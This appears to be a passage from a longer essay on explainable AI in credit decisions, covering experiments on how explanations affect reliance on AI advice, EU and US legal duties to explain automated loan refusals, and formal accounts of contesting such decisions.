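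One experiment shows how explanations can raise accuracy without helping people spot errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable. Participants received advice from the language model GPT-5.1, and half also saw its written reasons. Three car experts had determined the correct answers, and the researchers chose listings on which the model was right 75% of the time.

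| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was right | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Followed the advice when it was wrong | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Correct decisions | 62.4% | 65.4% |

The three-point gain in correct decisions was statistically significant, but it came from following the advice more often, which raises accuracy when most of the advice is right. Mishra and colleagues found no sign that participants had become better at catching the model's mistakes. Both groups would have been right more often, 75% of the time, if they had accepted all of the advice.

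Some participants also saw the model's verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the technical specifications alone. Mishra and colleagues had selected the listings so that agreement between these verdicts was unrelated to whether the overall advice was correct. Participants still followed the advice more often when they saw the verdicts agree, but seeing them disagree did not change their decisions.

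Whether such a change is welcome depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Compared with people who saw only the overall advice, those who saw both the explanations and the separate verdicts followed about seven more correct recommendations in every 100 decisions and caught two fewer errors. That is an improvement if all mistakes are equally bad, but not if missing an error is more than about three and a half times as harmful as overruling good advice, as it might be when a hospital discharges patients.

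Other experiments with language models have found the same pattern without the gain in accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who saw only an AI prediction followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones. Adding explanations led participants to follow both kinds more often, with a larger increase for incorrect predictions in some cases. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large preregistered experiment in which explanations also increased reliance on both right and wrong answers from a language model.

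### Trust as a measure of success

Evidence from medicine looks more favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, reports that explainable AI increased trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments and that diagnostic performance was better in 23 of 34 studies. In one of them, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with an AI system that included explanations.

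Many of these studies compared doctors' performance before and after they received the AI's help, so the improvement may have come from the predictions rather than the explanations. To measure what explanations add, researchers need a comparison group that sees the same predictions without them. Haag made that comparison separately, and most of the apparent benefit disappeared.

The results on trust are even harder to interpret, because more trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) reports interviews with nine doctors and five teachers about what they would do with information about an AI system. One doctor wanted to know which variables a drug-dosing model used. When asked what this would lead to, the doctor struggled to name an action and said, "I think I would trust the application more." That would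 be reasonable if some lists of variables would have lowered the doctor's trust. If any list would have raised it, the doctor would be trusting the application more because it came with an explanation, regardless of the explanation's content.

People may also use an explanation in place of the evidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on the AI tended to use its explanations more and the underlying evidence less. These are correlations, and they may arise because people who already distrust a system look at the evidence.

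### When explanations helped

It seems to matter whether people find out if they were right. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, which had found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, and that explanations did not change this. They separated studies that told participants the correct answer after each case from those that did not.

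An analysis of 74 studies measured how far a person and an AI working together outperformed the better of the two alone, in standard deviations. When people got explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse, at −0.31. When they got both, it did better, at 0.30, though the uncertainty around this estimate includes zero. A plausible reason is that feedback lets people learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. The evidence is tentative because only 10 of the studies gave feedback and none assigned it at random. The result is also discouraging for lenders, because their loan officers would get such feedback late or never.

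Explanations can also help if they make an answer easier to check. In two studies Buijsman cites, people given explanations designed for this purpose followed fewer wrong answers and performed better overall. He also describes an experiment by Spatola in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Those who received only answers came to rely on it more than those who also received explanations, and kept relying on it when its answers got worse.

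How much people can check an explanation probably depends on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several kinds of help and found that explanations written by language models worked best for logical reasoning in words. A reader can test each step of a logical argument, but needs to know the market to test a claim that a used car's mileage justifies its price. In the preregistered experiment on language models, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or when the explanation contradicted itself, both of which gave them something to check.

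Explanations may also help people judge their own abilities. In two experiments with domain experts, *Knowing (Not) to Know* tested explanations of a model's overall logic rather than of its individual predictions. Experts who received these explanations became better at recognising which tasks they could do well, and so delegated to the AI more often and more effectively.

Buijsman argues that the disappointing results are not evidence against explanation as such. In many of these experiments, people who saw attributions or counterfactuals were no better than others at predicting what the system would do, so they had probably not understood it. This is a fair defence of possible future explanations, but a lender that wants to rely on existing ones has to show that its officers understand them.

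### What the people affected will accept

An explanation serves a different purpose for someone who has lost a case, because she doesn't make the decision. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and some received no explanation. ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives the results on seven-point scales.

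Participants' confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Their emotional trust in it rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 when they read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 when they read how it reached its recommendation. These effects are substantial, although even people who received explanations leaned slightly towards appealing. The rulings were also imagined, so someone who has really lost her home may react differently.

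The experiment varied what people were told about the AI, not whether the ruling was correct, so it gives no reason to think that the people who gave up on appealing were those with weak cases. Suppose a lender refuses 200 applicants, 100 wrongly and 100 correctly, and 60 from each group would normally complain. The table compares two explanations the lender could send.

| | No explanation | Reassuring explanation | Specific explanation |
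|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints from 100 people refused correctly | 60 | 45 | 30 |
| Complaints from 100 people refused wrongly | 60 | 45 | 80 |
| Total complaints | 120 | 90 | 110 |

The reassuring explanation, which describes a careful process, produces the fewest complaints, but it leaves 15 more wrongful refusals unchallenged than giving no explanation. The specific explanation tells people which debts the lender counted, so those with errors in their files discover them, and those without errors see that they have little to complain about. A lender that judged its letters by the number of complaints would wrongly choose the reassuring one.

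Some philosophers would object that this treats acceptance as worthless unless it leads to correct outcomes. Buijsman quotes Meyerson and Mackenzie, who argue that a just procedure must let defendants speak and present evidence even if the right result doesn't require it, and that people's perceptions of fairness should be taken seriously. The Dublin findings fit this view, since feeling respected was the strongest link between explanations and trust, accounting for 61 to 72% of the relationship. Courts also depend on losing parties obeying rulings they dislike, so a legal system in which every loser felt cheated would work badly even if its judgments were accurate.

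This is a good reason to explain decisions to everyone, including people whose appeals would fail. But Meyerson and Mackenzie value a procedure that actually takes people seriously. A court that wins acceptance with a false account of its AI has deceived the losing party, even if she feels respected. The participants learned something about the AI by reading an explanation, but they were not heard, because nobody asked for their side of the story. High acceptance therefore gives a court legitimacy only in Weber's descriptive sense.

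### The interpreter's trap

Officials have their own reasons to welcome explanations. *Escaping the “Interpreter’s Trap”* introduces a paper about US judges who receive risk scores from COMPAS. A judge who follows a high score can point to a scientific instrument if anyone criticises the decision. The judge is free to disagree with the score, but then has to defend a personal judgment and takes the blame if the defendant reoffends.

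The paper calls this situation the interpreter's trap and argues that post-hoc explanations make it worse. An explanation that attributes a score to "prior arrests" gives the judge a convenient phrase to cite. It does not show whether arrests are a fair measure of dangerousness in a heavily policed neighbourhood, or whether this defendant's arrests should count against him. The explanation makes the decision easier to defend without reducing the uncertainty in the score.

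The loan officer has the same incentives. If he approves the applicant despite the model's estimate of 0.56 for her and she defaults, his manager will ask why he ignored the model. If he refuses her and she would have repaid, nobody will know. He might feel uneasy giving the model's output as his only reason for refusing her, but an explanation lets him write "high existing debt" and close the file without asking whether the debt is hers.

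The paper is a conceptual study of one tool and doesn't measure how often judges behave this way. It does suggest another reason people might follow advice more when it comes with an explanation, which is that the explanation may protect them from blame even if it doesn't make them more convinced. The experiments on hotel reviews and used cars cannot detect this motive because nobody in them could be blamed for a decision. If this motive is common in practice, improving the explanations will not be enough.

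The paper recommends readable models and an effective right to contest decisions. It describes readable models as necessary but not sufficient, since an official can avoid responsibility by pointing to a simple formula as easily as to a chart of Shapley values. Loan officers are rarely asked for reasons when they agree with the model, which gives them an incentive to agree. A lender could reduce that incentive directly by reviewing a random sample of those cases and asking for reasons there too.

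### A test an organisation can run

An organisation can find out whether explanations help its staff by testing the staff on cases where it already knows whether the system was right. A lender could use closed files, so that the test affects no applicants. For wrong recommendations, it could choose refusals that it later traced to a mistake, such as another customer's debt recorded against the applicant, and include the creditor's letter that would have revealed the mistake. A default alone would not show that a recommendation was wrong, because some applicants correctly rated low-risk still default.

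The lender then randomly assigns officers to see the recommendations with or without explanations. As in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, each officer decides before seeing the recommendation and again afterwards, which shows whether the advice changed the decision or only matched it. The table gives invented results for two kinds of explanation, assuming the system is right in 80% of cases.

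| | Recommendation only | With explanation A | With explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right recommendations | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Followed wrong recommendations | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Gap | 20 points | 20 points | 50 points |
| Correct decisions overall | 72% | 78% | 84% |

Explanation A raises accuracy by six points, but the gap hasn't changed, so officers are only agreeing more often, and they miss more errors than before. A lender that looked only at the last row might adopt explanation A without seeing this. Officers would be right 80% of the time if they accepted everything. With explanation B, they catch most of the errors and do better than the system alone.

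Wrong recommendations may be rare, so the lender will probably need to include more of them in the test than officers normally see. It should then weight the results by the system's real error rate, because accuracy in a test where half the advice is wrong is a poor guide to overall accuracy in daily use. The lender could also give a third group explanations taken from other applicants' files. If these raise agreement as much as the real ones do, officers are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

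Sample size is the main practical limit on testing how explanations affect decisions. With 240 participants making 16 decisions each, Mishra and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 3.7 points or more between people with and without explanations. A lender with 20 officers can detect only a large effect, so finding no difference would not prove that its explanations do no harm.

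## What the law requires a decision-maker to explain

The law requires a lender to give applicants explanations even if the lender's own tests show that those explanations do not help its officers. In the European Union, this duty comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a directive on consumer credit and the AI Act. Such a duty can require a lender to disclose what caused a decision, to justify the decision, or to give the applicant a way to challenge it, and a lender that does one of these thoroughly may still neglect the other two.

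### Letting a model decide alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice reads this right as a prohibition, so it protects a loan applicant even if she never objects. The lender may still let a model decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with her, if legislation authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. When the lender relies on the contract or on consent, she can give her side, contest the decision and demand that a person intervene.

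Article 22 therefore requires the lender to justify automating the decision, which is different from justifying the refusal. The number of applications the lender receives might help show that it needs a model, but is not a reason to refuse this applicant.

In October 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for breaching this prohibition and for telling drivers too little about automated decisions. Uber's systems blocked drivers' accounts without human involvement, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection regulators. Low customer ratings or suspected fraud led to a temporary block, and persistently low ratings led to a permanent one. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped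 the practices and appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

Even if Uber had perfectly explained every blocked account, it would have addressed only the authority's finding about information. The authority also found that no person had taken part in the decisions, and nothing Uber wrote afterwards could have changed that. Geßler's argument about prior permission holds for this kind of rule about human involvement.

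### Buying a score from a credit bureau

Many lenders buy their estimates. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, holds data on more than 68 million people (Huertas, *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*). In the guest commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), Hubrig (2026) writes that banks used to refer people with bad scores to SCHUFA, which would reply that it had only supplied a probability and that the bank had made the decision.

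In December 2023, the Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 that a credit bureau makes an automated decision merely by calculating a score, if another company's choice to enter, continue or end a contract depends decisively on that score. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the bureau would owe people no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the other company could not give one because it had never seen the calculation.

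If our lender bought the figure of 0.56 and automatically refused everyone at or below 0.60, the bureau would have made the decision for the purposes of Article 22, even if the lender signed the refusal letter. If loan officers often departed from the score for reasons of their own, the bureau probably would not have made the decision. The test on closed files described earlier also shows how often officers overrule a recommendation. If they almost never do, the lender will struggle to argue that people make its decisions.

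### Meaningful information about the logic

After an automated decision, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles the applicant to request "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and likely consequences of the processing. For several years, it was unclear how much explanation that phrase required.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on what a company must explain about an automated credit assessment. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had neither given her meaningful information nor adequately explained why it couldn't. The court responsible for enforcing that finding then asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do.

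According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which of her personal data it used and how. The words "actually applied" in effect require the description to be faithful. If a lender tells our applicant that her debt lowered her score when the model lowered it because of her postcode, the lender has broken the law, even if debt is a plausible reason. The press release gives no test for faithfulness, so a lender that wants to prove it will need evidence, such as results from altering the model's inputs and from predicting its output on new cases.

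The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so disclosing the algorithm is not enough. If our lender sent the applicant every weight in a neural network, she still wouldn't understand the decision. The Court suggests it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The sentence about owing 7,500 euros does this, but it shouldn't be the whole answer. It would remain true even if the model also used her postcode, and she is entitled to know which data the lender used.

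The explanation must enable the person affected to understand and challenge the decision. It doesn't have to show that the decision was right, so a lender could comply with Article 15 by admitting that its model had lowered an applicant's score because of her surname.

Companies often reply that their scoring method is a trade secret. The Court held that a company that wants to withhold information on this ground must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. National legislation cannot exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. In Bovens's terms, the company has to account to a forum even for what it keeps from the customer. But the customer may have to trust a judge's view of information she never sees, and she cannot point out an error that only she would recognise.

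### The German judgments of October 2026

German courts applied these rulings to SCHUFA and disagreed about how much an individual has to prove. In OLG München (2025), the Munich Higher Regional Court held that people could invoke Article 22 against scoring only if they showed concretely that a score had been decisive in their own case. Few people could show this, because the bank holds the evidence. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a lower court instead presumed that a company that pays for scores relies on them, and left it to the bureau to show otherwise.

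On 21 October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, decided four cases brought by people who had received letters from SCHUFA in 2023. *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that SCHUFA had already given the claimants their stored data and the scores it had passed on over the previous twelve months, with probabilities of repayment and a risk rating for each type of data. The claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the scores, and the Higher Regional Court in Dresden had ruled in their favour.

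SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the Federal Court of Justice set aside the Dresden judgments as far as they went against it and sent the cases back for a new hearing. But the court's written reasons, described in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), are much better for consumers than the result. Where a score was decisive for a contract, SCHUFA must disclose the rating it gave each category of data and how much each rating counted relative to the others. SCHUFA cannot avoid this duty merely by asserting that its method is a business secret. In 2014, under an older German law, the same court had protected the score formula, the weights and the choice of comparison groups as trade secrets (Blasek, 2025).

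The judges also made it easier to prove that a score was decisive. They named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much from consumers. Under the new approach, which Hubrig calls a "lightning and thunder" rule, the court presumes that a score caused a refusal if the refusal came soon after SCHUFA sent the score.

SCHUFA won because the Dresden court had not established whether each individual score had been decisive. The Dresden court must now do so, and the claimants must redraft two requests that were too vague. The judges also questioned whether the right to an explanation covers the "base score", since SCHUFA calculates it only for consumers' own information.

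Hubrig objects that people now get a full explanation only after they have lost a loan or a flat, which turns a right to control one's own data into a way to limit damage. The wording of Article 15 partly supports this objection, because it requires information about the logic "at least" in cases of automated decision-making, which leaves room for a wider duty. But the harm is smaller than it first appears, because anyone can ask for their stored data and have errors corrected without waiting for a refusal. Our applicant could discover another customer's debt in her file at any time, though she couldn't learn in advance how heavily it would count.

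The dispute concerned old letters, and SCHUFA replaced its scoring method in March 2026. The judgments still matter because they interpret the GDPR, which also applies to the new method. A new German rule, in force since 20 November 2026, can limit the data a score may use. Bitkom (2026), an industry association, objected that a draft of the rule prohibited any use of address data. Under such a prohibition, a faithful explanation that includes the applicant's postcode is enough to show that the score was unlawful.

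### The consumer credit directive

Lenders in the EU have a more specific duty under Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026. A directive takes effect through national legislation, so an applicant relies on her own country's version.

The duty arises whenever a lender uses automated processing of personal data in assessing whether someone can repay. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an officer make the final decision. As Górski explains, the applicant can obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. She can also give the lender her view and ask it to review both the assessment and the refusal. If the lender refuses her credit, it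 must tell her that it used automated processing and how she can contest the result.

The provision's mention of risks is unusual. One obvious risk is that an estimate drawn from other people's records will be wrong about the applicant, so a lender that describes its model as objective and doesn't mention error has arguably not complied. But the lender doesn't have to show that 0.60 is a sensible limit or that the error rate is acceptable. Górski wants courts to read a legal justification into the provision, and its wording doesn't rule that out. The lender also reviews its own decision, so the applicant needs an authority or a court if the lender refuses to change the decision.

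### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act contains its own right to explanation. Article 86 covers decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, such as one used for credit scoring or recruitment, but excludes systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain from the organisation using the system "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

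The phrase "main elements of the decision" covers more than the model. In the loan case, the limit of 0.60 is surely a main element, and so is a rule that an officer applies after seeing the estimate. Article 86 therefore comes closer than the GDPR to Buijsman's proposal that institutions should explain the decision and not only the system. Still, disclosing that the limit is 0.60 does not give a reason for it.

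On paper, the right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, but it is hard to determine whether the right is already available. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the timetable. The amended Article 113 defers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the affected uses. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment doesn't mention it. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that obligations the amendment doesn't specifically address keep their original dates.

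Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems, and Article 6(2), which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is in one of the deferred sections. An applicant could argue that her lender's system is covered because Annex III already lists it. The lender could answer that no system in Annex III is legally high-risk before December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. The lender's reading fits the text slightly better, but it leaves a right in force that nobody can use for sixteen months, and courts tend to avoid such results.

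For high-risk systems on the market before the deferred rules start, the amended Article 111(2) applies the Act to operators only if the design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that keeps an older model unchanged could therefore remain outside Article 86 after 2027.

Article 86 may not apply to lenders, because it applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski concludes that Article 18(8) of the credit directive takes its place. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) gives credit scoring as an example of a high-risk system and describes the duties under Article 86 without mentioning this exception. The words "to the extent" suggest a middle position, in which the directive covers the explanation of the credit assessment but Article 86 could still add something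 about the rest of the decision. Whether Article 86 applies matters little for our applicant, but much more for a job candidate whom an employer rejects with the help of a ranking system. If a manager made the final choice, the candidate may have no right under Article 15(1)(h), and no equivalent of the credit directive protects her.

### Specific reasons in the United States

Since the 1970s, US law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must either state its principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. The reasons must be specific, so a lender cannot simply write that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach the qualifying score.

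Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must be factors it actually scored, but it needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. Our lender could therefore list only "existing debt" and "income". That would help her find an error in her file, but it wouldn't tell her how much difference the debt had made or what change would have been enough for approval.

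The commentary also lets a lender choose the reasons in different ways. The lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for people who passed or only just passed. These are the two comparison groups from the loan case, so one accurate and lawful notice could lead with her debt and another with her income, and each would give her a different idea of what to fix.

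In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, issued guidance stating that lenders that use complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons, even if they don't understand the model. This duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, which make no exception for complex models, so it holds whether or not the bureau keeps the guidance in place.

### Matching explanations to duties

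| Duty | Cause of the decision | Justification | Means of challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not required | For automating the decision, but not for the refusal | Human intervention and a right to contest |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Which data the model used, and how | Not required | The information must make a challenge possible |
| Credit directive, Article 18(8) | Logic, risks and effect on the decision | Not required by the wording | Giving her view and a review by the lender |
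| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role | Perhaps partly, through the "main elements" | No procedure of its own |
| US Regulation B | Principal reasons | Not required | No procedure of its own |

Nearly all these duties require the lender to disclose causes, so the explanation methods described earlier are relevant, but none of the duties prescribes a method. Sovrano and colleagues rated ten methods on properties that the AI Act's explanation duties call for, using a scale from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully present). Their ratings for LIME, SHAP and DiCE, which searches for counterfactuals, differ widely.

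| | LIME | SHAP | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes only inputs that mattered | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Leaves out no input that mattered | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Gives similar explanations for similar cases | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The ratings are expert opinions. Sovrano and colleagues had ChatGPT propose scores, then revised every one after reviewing the literature, and they caution that the results do not prove compliance. SHAP's top marks apply only to exact Shapley values, and even those depend on the comparison group. I would give the most weight to LIME's low rating, because an explanation that changes from one run to the next is hard to defend as an account of the principles "actually applied".

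DiCE's low score for stability is less damaging. DiCE might report in one run that the applicant would have received the loan with 1,500 euros less debt, and in another that she would have received it with a higher income. Both statements can be true, and anyone can check them by running the model. But the lender could choose the one that suits it, so it should decide in advance how to select counterfactuals and apply the same procedure to everyone.

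German law requires an explanation of how types of data weigh against each other, which a feature attribution can provide better than a counterfactual. A bureau that uses a logistic regression can easily meet this requirement because the model has fixed weights. A neural network has no single weight for debt, since the effect of debt may depend on income, so the bureau would have to give attributions for the individual case and explain how it had divided the joint effects. Article 86 covers the system's role in the procedure, which none of these methods can explain. The lender has to describe in words who sees the estimate, when they see it and what they may do about it.

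### A notice for the loan case

Suppose our lender is in the EU, runs its own model and refuses applicants automatically. The following notice is a reasonable attempt to meet both the GDPR and the credit directive.

1. We have refused your application for a loan. A computer model made this decision, and no employee took part in it.
2. The model used your existing debt of 9,000 euros, your income and your credit history. We enclose the figures we hold and the source of each one.
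3. The model compares your record with the records of past borrowers. It estimated your chance of repaying at 56%, and we lend only above 60%. The estimate may be wrong about you.
4. The average estimate for all applicants is 66%. Compared with that average, your debt lowered your estimate by 9 points and your income by 4, while your credit history raised it by 3.
5. If you had owed 7,500 euros and nothing else had been different, your estimate would have been 61% and we would have approved the loan. We cannot promise this result for a future application.
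6. You can ask an employee to explain the assessment, give us your own view and have us review the decision. You can also have wrong information corrected, complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

The notice is better than most refusal letters, and every line might be true, but each item depends on something the lender has not justified to her.

| Item | What remains unjustified |
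|---|---|
| 1 | Why the lender may leave the decision to a model |
| 2 | That the debt is hers, and that a lender needs these three kinds of information |
| 3 | That the estimates are reliable for people like her, that 60% is a fair limit and that it is the same for everyone |
| 4 | Why all applicants are the right comparison group |
| 5 | That someone who owes 1,500 euros less is in fact a better risk |
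| 6 | That the employee has the time, knowledge and authority to reverse the refusal |

The lender must be able to defend some of these points, but to a regulator or a court rather than to the applicant. Article 5 of the GDPR requires it to keep personal data accurate and to be able to demonstrate that it does, so a regulator can ask how it knows that the 9,000 euro debt is hers. Under equality law, a court can ask about different limits for women and men. The earlier letter gave more of a justification than this notice does, because it said that the lender had confirmed the debt with her creditor and that its losses would exceed its interest. None of the duties in this section clearly obliges the lender to include the statement about losses and interest. She can learn that the limit is 60%, and how far she fell short of it, without learning why it isn't 50%.

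## Using an explanation to contest a decision

After reading the refusal notice, the applicant could pay off 1,500 euros of debt and apply again, or she could ask the lender to review its decision. Paying off the debt would be recourse, which means acting to get a different decision in future while accepting that the present one was correct. Asking for a review would be the first step in contesting the decision. Contestability is a person's ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed.

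Huang and Grote describe recourse as cooperative, because the applicant assumes the lender judged her properly, and contesting as adversarial, because the lender may lose trust or face a lawsuit if she finds a mistake. For recourse, she needs to know about something she can change, such as her debt. To challenge discrimination, she needs to know whether the result depended on things she can't easily change, such as her sex or ethnicity. Huang and Grote conclude that a single counterfactual cannot be expected to serve both purposes.

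A counterfactual can mislead even as advice. The sentence about 7,500 euros assumes that only one figure changes, but paying off a loan might also close an old account and alter the applicant's credit history. The lender may also have replaced its model by the time she reapplies. If the point of recourse is to let people plan, the lender should say how long it will honour the advice, but the notice includes no such commitment.

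In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) object that recourse shifts responsibility for bad outcomes from the people who design decision systems to the people affected by them. If the debt in an applicant's file is wrong, a lender that advises her to pay off 1,500 euros is asking her to pay for the lender's mistake.

### What makes a decision wrong

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, by Timo Freiesleben, Kristof Meding and Gunnar König, gives contestability a formal definition. It compares three decisions about the same person, where 1 means approval and 0 means refusal:

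- The normatively correct decision is d\*(i) = y, where y is 1 if person i would repay and 0 if not.
- The epistemically correct decision is d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here x is her true record, p(x) is the true chance that someone with that record repays, and τ is the lender's limit.
- The actual decision is d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here x̃ is the record the lender holds and p̂ is its model.

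For our applicant, p̂(x̃) is 0.56 and τ is 0.60, so the actual decision is a refusal. A decision is "normatively correct" here if it matches the fact the lender cares about, even if it is not fair or lawful. Freiesleben and colleagues hold lenders to their own principles because they expect people to settle most disputes by negotiation, not in court. A lender that wants to lend to people who will repay has a reason to listen to evidence that the applicant will.

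They then distinguish four levels of contestability, from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest.

| Level | What is wrong | What it would mean for the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision gets the person wrong | She would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision departs from what her true record supports | More than 60 of every 100 people with her true record repay |
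| Somewhere contestability | The model makes such a mistake about someone with a similar record | The lender wrongly approves or refuses a similar applicant |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for someone with a similar record | A similar applicant's estimate is too high or too low |

If the lender's data are accurate, an epistemic mistake about an applicant implies a mistaken decision in some case close to hers, which in turn implies an inaccurate estimate in some case close to hers. The reverse implications do not hold. Normative contestability is a separate matter, because a lender can follow its policy perfectly and still refuse people who would have repaid.

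### Checking an explanation against intuition

Selbst and Barocas argue that people who are told how a model works usually rely on intuition to judge whether it is acceptable. In one of their examples, researchers found that a model had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Anyone who knows a little about asthma can see that something has gone wrong. The asthma patients in the data had done better because they went to hospital sooner and received faster, more focused treatment.

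Selbst and Barocas also warn against relying on this method. Intuition is enough to catch obvious mistakes, but many of the patterns that models find are strange without being clearly wrong. They cite a study in which employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. That could be a coincidence or a sign of some relevant trait, and it is easy to come up with an intuitive explanation for either.

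Even if the intuition is correct, its conflict with an explanation doesn't show that the decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict reveals a mistake somewhere near the applicant, but they also construct cases in which the decision about her is right. The table follows their toy example, in which each applicant has a score x equal to the true chance of repayment, and the limit is 0.5. The model estimates this chance as 2x for scores below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for the rest.

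| Score and true chance | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.49 | 0.98 | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |

Suppose the applicant at 0.20 learns from a counterfactual that she would have received the loan at 0.26. She believes that people with such similar records should get the same decision, and in this case she is right. The model has therefore made a mistake, but its mistake was to approve the person at 0.26. She is in the same position if she compares herself with someone who owes 7,500 euros, because perhaps the lender should have refused them both.

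Her intuition that similar people should be treated alike also can't hold everywhere. Any approval limit separates applicants just above it from similar applicants just below it. Because a chain of small differences connects the best applicant to the worst, a lender that treated every similar pair alike would have to approve everyone or refuse everyone.

LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's estimates for similar cases, can contradict people's expectation that a higher score will help, or at least not hurt. Around the applicant at 0.60, LIME would correctly show that a higher score lowers the estimate. The estimates there are wrong, but the model still decides correctly for every applicant within 0.1 of her, because their true chances and their estimates are all above the limit.

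Even this weak conclusion holds only if LIME varies the inputs independently and stays close to the applicant. Its formula must also fit well enough that the average squared gap between the formula and the model is smaller than the variance of the input's contribution to the formula. With a worse fit, the suspicious slope might come from LIME rather than the model.

The remaining method, Anchors, searches for a rule that nearly guarantees the model's decision in nearby cases, such as "income below 2,000 euros and debt above 8,000 means refusal". Such a rule can conflict with an intuition about sufficient reasons, such as "anyone who has repaid three earlier loans should be approved". Suppose the model refuses 95% of the nearby cases that fit the refusal rule. If more than 5% of all nearby cases fit that rule and also have three repaid loans, the model must be refusing someone who should be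 approved according to the intuition.

The argument is less convincing for Anchors than for the other methods. If our applicant has repaid three loans and the intuitive rule has no exceptions, the lender was wrong to refuse her, and she can show that without an anchor. Freiesleben and colleagues state their theorem for people who meet the intuitive rule, but the applicant in their counterexample doesn't meet it, because her score is 0.55 and the rule is to refuse anyone below 0.5. The main difficulty is finding a rule with no exceptions, since even a very high salary may not be a sufficient reason for a loan if the applicant has large debts.

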